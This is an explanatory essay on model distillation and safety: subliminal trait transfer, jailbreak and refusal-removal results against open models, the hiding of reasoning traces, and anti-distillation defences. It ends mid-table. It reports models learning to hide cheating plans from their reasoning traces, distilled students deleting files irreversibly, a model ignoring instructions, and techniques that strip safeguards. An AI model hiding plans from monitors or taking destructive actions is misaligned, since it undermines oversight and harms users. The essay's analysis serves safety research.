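Training on a safer model's replies made two of the three students less safe, and Llama's small rise could have been chance. The researchers partly attributed this to replies that discuss a sensitive subject carefully without refusing, which made up about a third of the training set. A small student may learn from these replies that it can discuss the subject, but not which details to withhold. When the researchers kept only the plain refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, while Gemma was still less safe.

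All three students also got worse at grade-school arithmetic problems, which suggests the training damaged their existing skills in general. Three somewhat larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

The experiment shows that copying a safe teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student, and that the outcome depends heavily on which replies the copier keeps. A copier who cares about refusals can choose replies that preserve them. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a frontier model trained on Claude's coding answers, because the students were small and the prompts were all harmful.

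### Habits that pass through clean data

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

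The same thing happened with a worse trait. The researchers used a teacher that had become hostile to people after training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. When both start from the same parameters, imitating any of the teacher's output pulls the student's parameters towards the teacher's, including those responsible for unrelated traits. Training a student with different starting parameters on the same output moves its parameters in a different direction.

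*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a destructive habit could pass through filtered data in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on 150 tasks in which the right step was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion in any form. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, which it could delete, archive or flag for review.

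The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untouched model. The teacher's habit explains only part of this increase. The teacher's plans were also short and abrupt, and students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks still chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials.

The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the model could look around before acting and its actions took effect. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untouched model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions on the same 150 tasks. This is good evidence that the habit itself passed through the filter, although the first test's results varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. The habit still passed to the students when the researchers had another model check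 the plans for hidden signs of deletion, which removed one plan out of 1,200.

Good habits may also pass from teacher to student. Dang and colleagues gave tasks that called for deletion to students of a teacher that favored reversible actions. The students chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the model before this training. The training data still contained reversible actions, so the students may have copied them directly.

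These experiments do little to support the labs' case. The Chinese companies build on their own base models, and the hidden effect is weak between different model families. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the rate of destructive choices rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and it fell in one of the three runs. The labs also say their models are careful, so any hidden traits that passed from Claude to a student should include some of Claude's caution. The findings are more worrying for a company that distils from a careless model and relies on a keyword filter to clean the data.

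### How well do Chinese models refuse?

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), the May 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek had not fixed the problem by the following spring. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published in May by the research group FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill got past them 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged.

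Zhipu's models are harder to characterise. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it to carry out with tools. On sensitive biology questions, it was more cautious than the other Chinese models but far less cautious than the American ones. Zhipu had evidently trained GLM-5.2 to refuse, but the training mostly worked on requests that sounded malicious. Exploit-writing is also a normal part of defensive work, so a developer may decide to allow it.

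Moonshot's models show a similar mixture. In an April 2026 evaluation by Yong and colleagues, described by the technology site Nexairi Mentis, Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological and other weapons than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. Yet the unaltered model refused every request in a standard set of harmful prompts. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint report by British and American government testers, found that the safeguards of its successor, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

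CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, where Zhipu's filters could not operate. It tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. This fairly compares what an attacker can get from each product, but it exaggerates the difference in how much caution each developer trained into its model, which is the only part that distillation could have changed.

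### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the labs' best example. The following month, Anthropic researchers published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards in place, though that result may again reflect Anthropic's filters as well as its training.

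There is little doubt that GLM-5.3 is skilled at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The benchmark runs each exploit the model writes and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute concluded on 2 October that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later, it published very different results for GLM-5.3.

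| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Flaws where it took control of execution |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |

The institute nearly missed this result because GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points at first. The score was low because the model never submitted its code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the researchers changed how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the score rose more than tenfold. The corrected run cost about $680. The test used flaws that were already public and left out the browser's other defences, so the scores don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into an up-to-date copy of Chrome.

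Other testers agree that it is unusually capable for an open model. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

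It is much less clear whether this skill came from copying. The exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu took place in June and July, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. That timing and the large jump in hacking scores from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 are both consistent with the exchanges having contributed to GLM-5.3.

Zhipu gives a different explanation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, which is reinforcement learning. Both explanations can be true because, according to Anthropic, Zhipu also used Claude to help develop its training systems. Claude could have saved Zhipu's engineers time without writing any of the exploits GLM-5.3 learned from.

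The Japanese scores give Zhipu's explanation some support. GLM-5.3 did much better than Opus 4.8, and a model trained only to imitate another seldom beats it by so much. Refusals by Opus 4.8 don't seem to explain the gap, since it earned 38% of the available points on the same benchmark when CAISI tested it without Anthropic's filters, compared with GLM-5.3's 52% in Japan. If Zhipu gave up on Fable and learned hacking mainly from Opus models, its own training must have added a good deal. It could also have copied a stronger OpenAI model.

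Kimi K3 makes the link between copying and hacking ability look even weaker. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 to make the model, yet Kimi K3 scored only 32% on ExploitBench and did not achieve full control on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this shortfall. That is plausible, because filters block many of the replies that would teach advanced exploits. But if distillation leaves a model weak at the most dangerous tasks, this also undermines the first premise of the safety argument.

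### The open-weights objection

None of these evaluations shows that distillation left the models unguarded. Zhipu chose its own safeguards for GLM-5.3. The company said it had added several layers, the reporters Baptista and Chen wrote, including screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Zhipu then published the weights under a permissive licence. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it did so after only two weeks of safety evaluation with chosen security partners, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

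Once the weights were public, anyone could run GLM-5.3 without the screening and monitoring. People can also remove the trained-in refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2024) showed that when a model is about to refuse, its internal activity shifts in a particular direction. In a method called abliteration, someone with the weights finds that direction by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights so that the model can't produce it. The researchers did this with 13 open models and barely affected their other abilities.

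Further fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. According to Nexairi Mentis, an expert needed about ten hours and less than $500 of computing to cut Kimi K2.5's refusals on the standard harmful prompts from 100% to 5%. The altered model gave detailed instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons.

American open models are no harder to alter. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. Meta had put a lot of work into the model's safety training, and no lab has accused Meta of copying it from a competitor. An attacker willing to spend a few hundred dollars therefore gains little by choosing an open model that starts with weaker refusals.

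Initial refusals matter more for people who won't or can't alter a model. CAISI's safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2 only with closed American models, so the best comparisons with an open American model are somewhat old. In January 2025, Cisco's researchers used an automated jailbreak to try 50 harmful prompts on several models. Two open models, R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, gave harmful replies to 100% and 96% of the prompts, while the closed models ranged from 86% for GPT-4o to 26% for o1-preview. Llama's result was much closer to R1's than to that of the best closed American model.

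Cisco tested a group of open models again in November 2025, using attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Success rates ranged from about 26% against a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to about 93% against a model from Mistral, a French developer. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were also among the more vulnerable. Cisco attributed the differences largely to how much each developer had emphasised safety. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation from its own models, so a distilled open model can be relatively robust if its developer prioritises safety.

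There is little reason to expect that a lab behind the frontier would build safer models if it never copied. Zhipu would still have to decide how much to spend on safety training, and it would still earn users' goodwill by publishing the weights. An independent developer also has to create its own examples of refusal, which a copier can collect from Claude almost for free, so its model could even end up less cautious than a copied one.

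A developer that builds dangerous skills into a model itself needs staff who understand them, and those people may notice the risks and know how to test for them. A company that copies the skills from another model's answers could release them without that knowledge, so copying might make a follower less safe. But Zhipu clearly knew about GLM-5.3's hacking skills, since it published the model's hacking scores at launch and delayed releasing the weights because of them.

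### Does copying bring the danger sooner?

The labs have a better reply, which holds whether or not copied models keep the original's refusals. If a company will release its models without adequate safeguards anyway, distillation is harmful as long as it helps the company reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

A few months can matter a great deal in computer security. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights about the end of August. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had four to five months before anyone could download a model of roughly similar skill. If Zhipu would have taken two months longer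 without Claude, defenders could have had more than six months.

The evidence that copying saved Zhipu this much time is weak. NSA, CISA and FBI state that companies distilling American models on a large scale, including Zhipu, have significantly shorter development times. This is probably true, since Zhipu presumably had some reason to send Claude millions of requests. But nobody has measured how many months copying saved Zhipu, and its practice environments might have produced most of the improvement.

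It is also uncertain how much harm the early release has done. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or so since its weights came out. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can also use GLM-5.3 to find flaws in their own software.

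## Why do labs hide their models' reasoning?

Labs hide reasoning traces because rivals can train on them, which threatens sales and may also spread dangerous skills. OpenAI named competitive advantage among its reasons when it began hiding them in 2024. The argument about dangerous skills came later, and an experiment OpenAI published in November 2026 partly supports it. But hiding traces also creates a safety risk, because it makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a model is going wrong.

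### From o1 to encrypted traces

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) printed several of the model's traces to show how it solved hard problems, but ChatGPT users would normally see only a summary. According to the essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, API developers paid for every token of reasoning and didn't get even the summary.

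OpenAI said it decided to hide its models' reasoning traces after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. It explained only the monitoring reason at any length. A trace might reveal that a model is manipulating a user, but only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the model to keep its traces polite or within the rules. It also didn't want users to see traces that hadn't been shaped by such training, so it hid them.

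Later research supports the worry about training. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning trace revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out of its trace. A lab that trained its model to produce traces suitable for the public could accidentally cause the same problem.

OpenAI didn't explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison interpreted this as OpenAI not wanting other models to train on reasoning work it had invested in. He was unhappy with the decision to hide the reasoning. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention copies without safeguards.

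DeepSeek let everyone read R1's full reasoning traces when it released the model in January 2025. Eleven days later Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told Reddit users that showing the whole chain of thought would lead to "competitive distillation". He added that OpenAI knew some users wanted to see it and would look for a balance. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) reported that by 7 February OpenAI was giving o3-mini users a fuller account of the model's reasoning, though still not the raw trace. The danger of a copied o3-mini can't have changed much in those three weeks, so OpenAI was probably responding to a competitor that showed more of its model's reasoning.

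Anthropic at first let users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the model's raw reasoning traces. *Claude's extended thinking*, published on 24 February 2025, argued that this would help users check the model's answers, and said that Anthropic's own researchers had looked for deception by comparing models' traces with their answers to users. It also discussed three drawbacks. The traces sounded less like Claude, they might not reflect how the model reached its answer, and attackers could study them to design better jailbreaks. It did not list copying by rivals as a drawback. Anthropic would encrypt only the harmful part of a trace, such as content about weapons, and expected to do so rarely.

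The worry about jailbreaks was justified. That month, Martin Kuo and colleagues published an attack that exploited models' displayed reasoning and cut o1's refusals of dangerous requests from 98% to below 2%. But OpenAI was already showing only summaries of o1's reasoning, so summaries don't remove this risk.

Anthropic switched to summaries of its models' reasoning in May 2025 with Claude 4. It gave length as the reason, saying that a smaller model condensed the longest reasoning traces and that about 95% were short enough to show in full. In *Extended thinking*, a guide for developers, Anthropic told customers who needed the full traces to contact its sales team.

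Google made a similar change the same month in AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. It had removed raw traces from the API some months earlier. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied to angry developers in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. He said very few people read the raw traces in the Gemini app and that summaries made a better product there. He accepted that developers had good reasons to want the raw traces, and said Google could explore restoring them in AI Studio.

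Kilpatrick mentioned neither safety nor copying. Still, a company worried about copying would remove reasoning traces from the API first, since they are easiest to collect automatically there. Google was more direct in February 2026, when it said that the campaign of 100,000 queries against Gemini had tried to extract the model's reasoning. Google called such extraction intellectual property theft and said that it does not usually put ordinary users at risk.

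The labs now also attach an encrypted copy of the reasoning to their replies, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task after a pause. An agent often pauses, for example to run a program's tests, and the customer's software then sends back the results along with the conversation so far. The software also sends back the encrypted reasoning, which it has stored but cannot read.

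As of November 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API returns the raw trace, according to the company's current guide, *Thinking*. Recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, don't provide even a summary unless the customer asks for one, which lets the answer start sooner. Claude may also refuse to write out its internal reasoning in the answer. *Thinking* says that summaries prevent misuse but doesn't specify what kind. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, so the misuse presumably includes copying.

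On 30 September 2026, OpenAI said it hides its models' reasoning because extracting it can reveal information that the final answer leaves out and help others reproduce the models' capabilities. Seven weeks later, it connected this to hacking and published an experiment.

### Do full traces teach more about hacking?

OpenAI used a teacher of the same class as GPT-6 Astra and gave it programming tasks and defensive security work. It then trained students that all started from the same model. One learned from the reasoning summaries that users see, and another learned from the full traces. Both then went through a small amount of reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. Finally, OpenAI tested them on two cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, and varied how much reasoning they could do. 日本時事新聞 reported these scores:

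| Benchmark | Stage | Reasoning budget (tokens) | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
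| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the largest budget, the student trained on full traces did better on both benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes the teacher's security work as defensive, yet the traces gave the student an advantage at writing exploits. OpenAI concludes that a large collection of full traces can teach skills beyond the permitted work that produced the traces. The labs need evidence like this for their dual-use argument, which they had previously supported mostly with lists of worrying capabilities.

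Students also seem to learn a good deal from summaries. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 73% as high as the student trained on full traces on ExploitBench, and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. It also scored higher than the full-trace student had before reinforcement learning. A copier who can see only summaries could therefore gain more from a little extra training than from stealing the traces, although doing both would work best.

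Some of that score must have come from the starting model and the reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries scored only 1.5% before reinforcement learning, so the summaries alone had not made it useful there. Training a third student with reinforcement learning but without the teacher's text would show how much the summaries contributed.

At the smallest budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, reversing the order. This is probably because a student trained on long traces also reasons at length and can run out of tokens before it finishes. But the larger budget matters more for safety, because a serious attacker could afford it. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's listed price, 520,000 output tokens would cost about $5.

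The exact scores deserve some caution because each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks is worth at most 2.4 percentage points. The 9.8-point advantage for full traces therefore amounts to about four tasks, and the reversal to about two. OpenAI tried one student model and one training method, and says it will test others. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that full traces usually, but not always, had the advantage before reinforcement learning, and kept it only at higher budgets afterwards.

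The experiment also leaves out another option a copier would have. Without OpenAI's full traces, Moonshot could still use full traces from an open model such as R1, not just summaries. A comparison with summaries can't show how much more Astra's traces would teach about hacking than R1's would.

A lab that cared only about sales would also want to hide its traces after seeing such results. Anthropic's similar test found the same advantage for repairing software, a skill that businesses pay for. However, hiding traces doesn't protect them completely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that copiers can approximate hidden traces well enough to gain about as much as they would from the originals.

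### What customers lose

Customers pay for reasoning that they can't read. Anthropic charges for all the tokens in the original trace, whether it returns a summary or no reasoning at all. At $50 per million tokens, a Claude Fable 5 response with 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer costs about $1.03, of which less than 3 cents is for the answer. The customer can't check whether the reasoning was useful, or even whether the token count is right.

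A lab could let outsiders verify its bills without publishing the reasoning traces. In 2025, Guoheng Sun and colleagues proposed a system called CoIn, in which a provider makes a cryptographic record of its hidden tokens that an auditor can use to check the count. Worries about copying explain why a lab might not show the trace to every customer, but not why nobody outside the lab should check the bill.

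Developers also lose a way to find mistakes. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported that after Google's change, one developer complained of having to guess why the model had failed, and of "incredibly frustrating, repetitive loops" while trying to fix things. Others had used the traces to improve their instructions to agents. If an agent books the wrong flight, the trace might show that it read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, and the developer could then specify the date format. A summary that mentioned only that the agent checked the dates would not reveal this error.

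Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, thinks people overrate raw traces. He told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of them, and that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He said a summary may be easier to follow but might not describe what the model did, and compared it to a teacher's tidy explanation of a problem that took several false starts to solve. His objection is strongest for casual users, because a developer looking for a fault can search the full trace for the step that went wrong, which a summary might leave out.

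Losing access to the reasoning trace is more serious when an agent can do damage. O’Shei argues that the trace often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and that a developer who sees it can stop the agent before it does something destructive. If a company asks an agent to free up disk space, the agent might reason that last month's backups are probably duplicates and then delete them. A program that scanned the trace could pause the agent before it deleted them. If only the agent's actions were visible, the first sign of trouble would be the command that deletes the backups.

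The encrypted copies have created another problem. Developers often shorten a long conversation to save money, for example by cutting a log file the agent has already read down to the lines that matter. 日本時事新聞 reports that with OpenAI's newest models, such a change makes the API discard the reasoning that came after the edited text. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the end of a conversation without changing earlier text, or to use its own tool for shortening it. For some accounts, Anthropic's API now returns an error if earlier text has changed, unless the developer agrees to drop the affected reasoning.

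### Who can watch for misbehaviour?

The best-known case for reading traces as a safety measure is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The paper argues that a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word, so it often has to solve a hard problem by writing down its steps and using the text as working memory. If a harmful plan takes many steps, parts of it should therefore appear in the trace, where a person or another model can find them.

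Baker and colleagues had already found that reading a model's reasoning traces could help catch it cheating. They used GPT-4o to monitor another OpenAI model on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the traces, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

Korbak and colleagues warn that this opportunity is fragile. Developers could train models to produce traces that look good, or build models that reason in numbers instead of words. More reinforcement learning could also make traces harder to read. They want labs to measure how well traces can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

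Traces are also incomplete. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time. Korbak and colleagues accept this limit and recommend monitoring as one safeguard among several. Omitting a hint is also less worrying than omitting a plan, since a model can use a hint without writing anything down.

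Labs that hide traces from customers can still read them, which is a good reply to the complaint that hiding traces prevents monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists such monitoring among the company's layers of protection, along with safety training, behavioural tests and code reviews. Its main finding, that models struggle to control their traces, is also reassuring, because a model that can't control its trace will find it hard to hide a plan from a monitor. Hiding traces from customers might also make the lab's own monitoring work better if it removes the pressure to polish them.

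But a lab's monitor often lacks information that the customer has. In the disk-space example, the company may know that those backups are the only copies of its accounts, while the lab's monitor can detect only that an agent is deleting old files, as the customer asked. A lab also decides which problems to look for and which to report to the customer.

Outside researchers lose the most when labs hide reasoning traces. With only API access, they can't check what a lab says about its monitoring, or whether the traces are becoming harder to read. They can study the traces of open models such as R1 and gpt-oss, but the most capable models may behave differently. Summaries are a poor substitute because another model writes them and may remove the oddities that researchers want to see.

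Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to raw traces from OpenAI's o3 for a joint study in September 2025. Some passages used ordinary words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in ways that were hard to interpret. If such language became common, it would be harder to monitor models by reading their traces. A summary in plain English would probably have hidden the problem.

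OpenAI also gave the evaluation group METR access to GPT-5's traces that year. Labs can therefore hide traces from customers and still show them to some independent researchers. But the labs choose the researchers and set the conditions, which is a weakness if the researchers are supposed to check the labs.

### Safety, competition or both?

The 2024 announcement is good evidence of a commercial motive, because OpenAI volunteered it. It is also good evidence of a safety motive, which at the time was to keep traces accurate enough to monitor. By November 2026, OpenAI's main concern was that copying the traces would pass on dangerous skills. This newer argument isn't necessarily an excuse, since o1 was far worse at hacking than GPT-6 Astra and a copy of it would have been much less dangerous. But OpenAI began hiding traces two years before the experiment that supports doing so.

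Despite its reluctance to show people untrained traces, OpenAI let anyone who downloaded gpt-oss, released in August 2025, read the model's traces. It said it had not directly trained them to look acceptable, so that developers and researchers could monitor them, and it warned developers not to show them to their own users. OpenAI could offer developers the traces of its closed models with the same warning. It doesn't, so it must have another reason to hide them, such as the fear of copying. That fear could be commercial or about safety, because gpt-oss was both less valuable and less dangerous than OpenAI's best models.

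A lab worried only about dangerous skills might hide only dangerous traces, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's experiment gives a fair reason to hide more than that for programming, because the student improved at exploits without copying traces of attacks. A filter that removed only the obviously harmful passages might have left most of the useful material in place. The case is weaker for other subjects, because OpenAI did not test whether traces about contract law or travel plans also improve hacking. A lab that hides those as well is protecting much more than the experiment covers. It might argue that general reasoning helps with everything, but it would need separate evidence for that.

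Looking at who gets access to full traces could help distinguish safety motives from commercial ones. A purely commercial lab might sell the traces to large customers who promised not to train on them, much as Anthropic's sales team could arrange access to Claude 4's. It would have less reason to give them to independent researchers, who pay little and may publish embarrassing findings. OpenAI's work with Apollo and METR is therefore modest evidence that safety matters to it, although such work also improves a lab's reputation. Wider access for researchers, on terms that the labs didn't set alone, would be stronger evidence, and it would restore some of the outside scrutiny that was lost when labs hid the traces.

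## Do the defences against distillation work?

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that the restrictions reduce copying enough to matter. Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that their newest defences make reasoning traces much harder to extract. But a determined copier could still collect enough text to train a useful model, or get it from a less protected company. Nobody has shown that the defences have led to fewer powerful models without safeguards.

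A lab can try to keep copiers from getting accounts, refuse requests that look like copying, or change its model's replies so that they make worse training data.

### Checking and closing accounts

In February, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers most often used these to set up fraudulent accounts. It also looks for patterns across accounts, since a single distillation request usually looks innocent. It gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

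The lab can then close the accounts. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of them, some less than two hours after they began an attack. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an AI-written Chinese news brief from DoNews.

These numbers measure the labs' effort better than their success, because resellers replace banned accounts with new ones. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, each of the 3,500 accounts made about 70 exchanges every two hours. If Anthropic had closed them all after two hours, the campaign would still have collected about 250,000 exchanges, and could have collected as many again with the next batch of accounts. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are slow or expensive to open.

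Anthropic also shares technical indicators, such as suspicious internet addresses, with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. A reseller often buys access from several companies, so an address that Anthropic has linked to fake accounts could help Google find the same reseller. This works only until the reseller changes its addresses and payment details.

### Refusing requests

The newest request controls mainly protect the reasoning trace. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 against simulated attacks and runs classifiers (models that sort text into categories) on both requests and replies. O'Shei notes that the classifiers also check what the model sends to outside tools, which could otherwise reveal its reasoning to the customer.

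Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. In systems of this kind, a model that needs little compute usually screens everything, and a more thorough one examines whatever the first one flags. According to 许, Anthropic says the classifier has stopped several new types of attack and wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests.

Anthropic has also restricted where its encrypted traces can be used. Older Claude models can't read the traces of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request can reuse the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it. So a copier can't take a trace from a well-protected model and get one that is easier to trick to reveal it. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September it has also charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

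### Making replies worse to learn from

Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the teacher's choice of words. The lab keeps a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student. It also makes a second version of this model, with the parameters shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task such as mathematics. If the worsened version finds a word more likely than the normal version does, then training on that word should push a student in the same harmful direction. The teacher gives such words extra weight, choosing each word w with a probability proportional to

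p(w) · e^(λΔ(w)), where Δ(w) = [log p_worse(w) − log p_normal(w)] / ε.

Here p(w) is the teacher's usual probability for the word, p_worse and p_normal are the probabilities from the two versions of the small model, and ε is the size of the shift between them. The lab sets λ, and a value of zero leaves the teacher unchanged. Suppose the teacher would normally choose one word 70% of the time and another 30%. If λΔ is 0 for the first word and 1 for the second, the odds of the second rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the teacher chooses it 54% of the time. Over hundreds of words, these changes should make the trace harder to learn from while still usually leading to the right answer.

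The method also makes the teacher worse. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that it cut a student's accuracy on school mathematics by about 40% when it cut the teacher's by 20%. A lab would struggle to sell a model weakened that much.

Trace rewriting avoids this problem because it starts after the teacher has reached its answer. In 2025, Ding and colleagues trained a small model to remove a teacher's remarks to itself and reorder its intermediate conclusions, while keeping the information a reader would want. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.9% on AIME after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.2% after training on the originals, a difference of about two problems out of 30. The summaries that labs now show alter the traces more heavily and remove more of what customers could use.

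Labs can also plant false material. Libon and colleagues describe leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the API silently added made-up tools to the instructions in some sessions. A model trained on recordings of those sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist.

A watermark can help a lab prove that a rival trained on its model's replies, though it doesn't make them less useful for training. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, with a new division after each word, and the model slightly favours the "green" half. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about seven, so a count of 130 would almost never occur by chance. A model trained on watermarked text can inherit the preference. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta found they could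 detect such training in an open-weight model even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. This kind of test could settle some of the disputes over Chinese models, but the cases Anthropic and OpenAI have published rely on account records.

### Nine defences on the same replies

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of changing a teacher model's replies. The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its long reasoning mode switched off, answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang then trained a separate copy of a smaller student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each altered set of replies.

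Three versions used another model to paraphrase the replies. Another three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the replies with plausible wrong answers, a method researchers call poisoning. The others cut the replies off at a fixed length, or removed the working and left only the final answer. The last column of the table shows how much each change reduced the quality of the teacher's own replies, averaged over the three tests.

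| Change to the replies | Student: maths | Student: code | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Loss of quality for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
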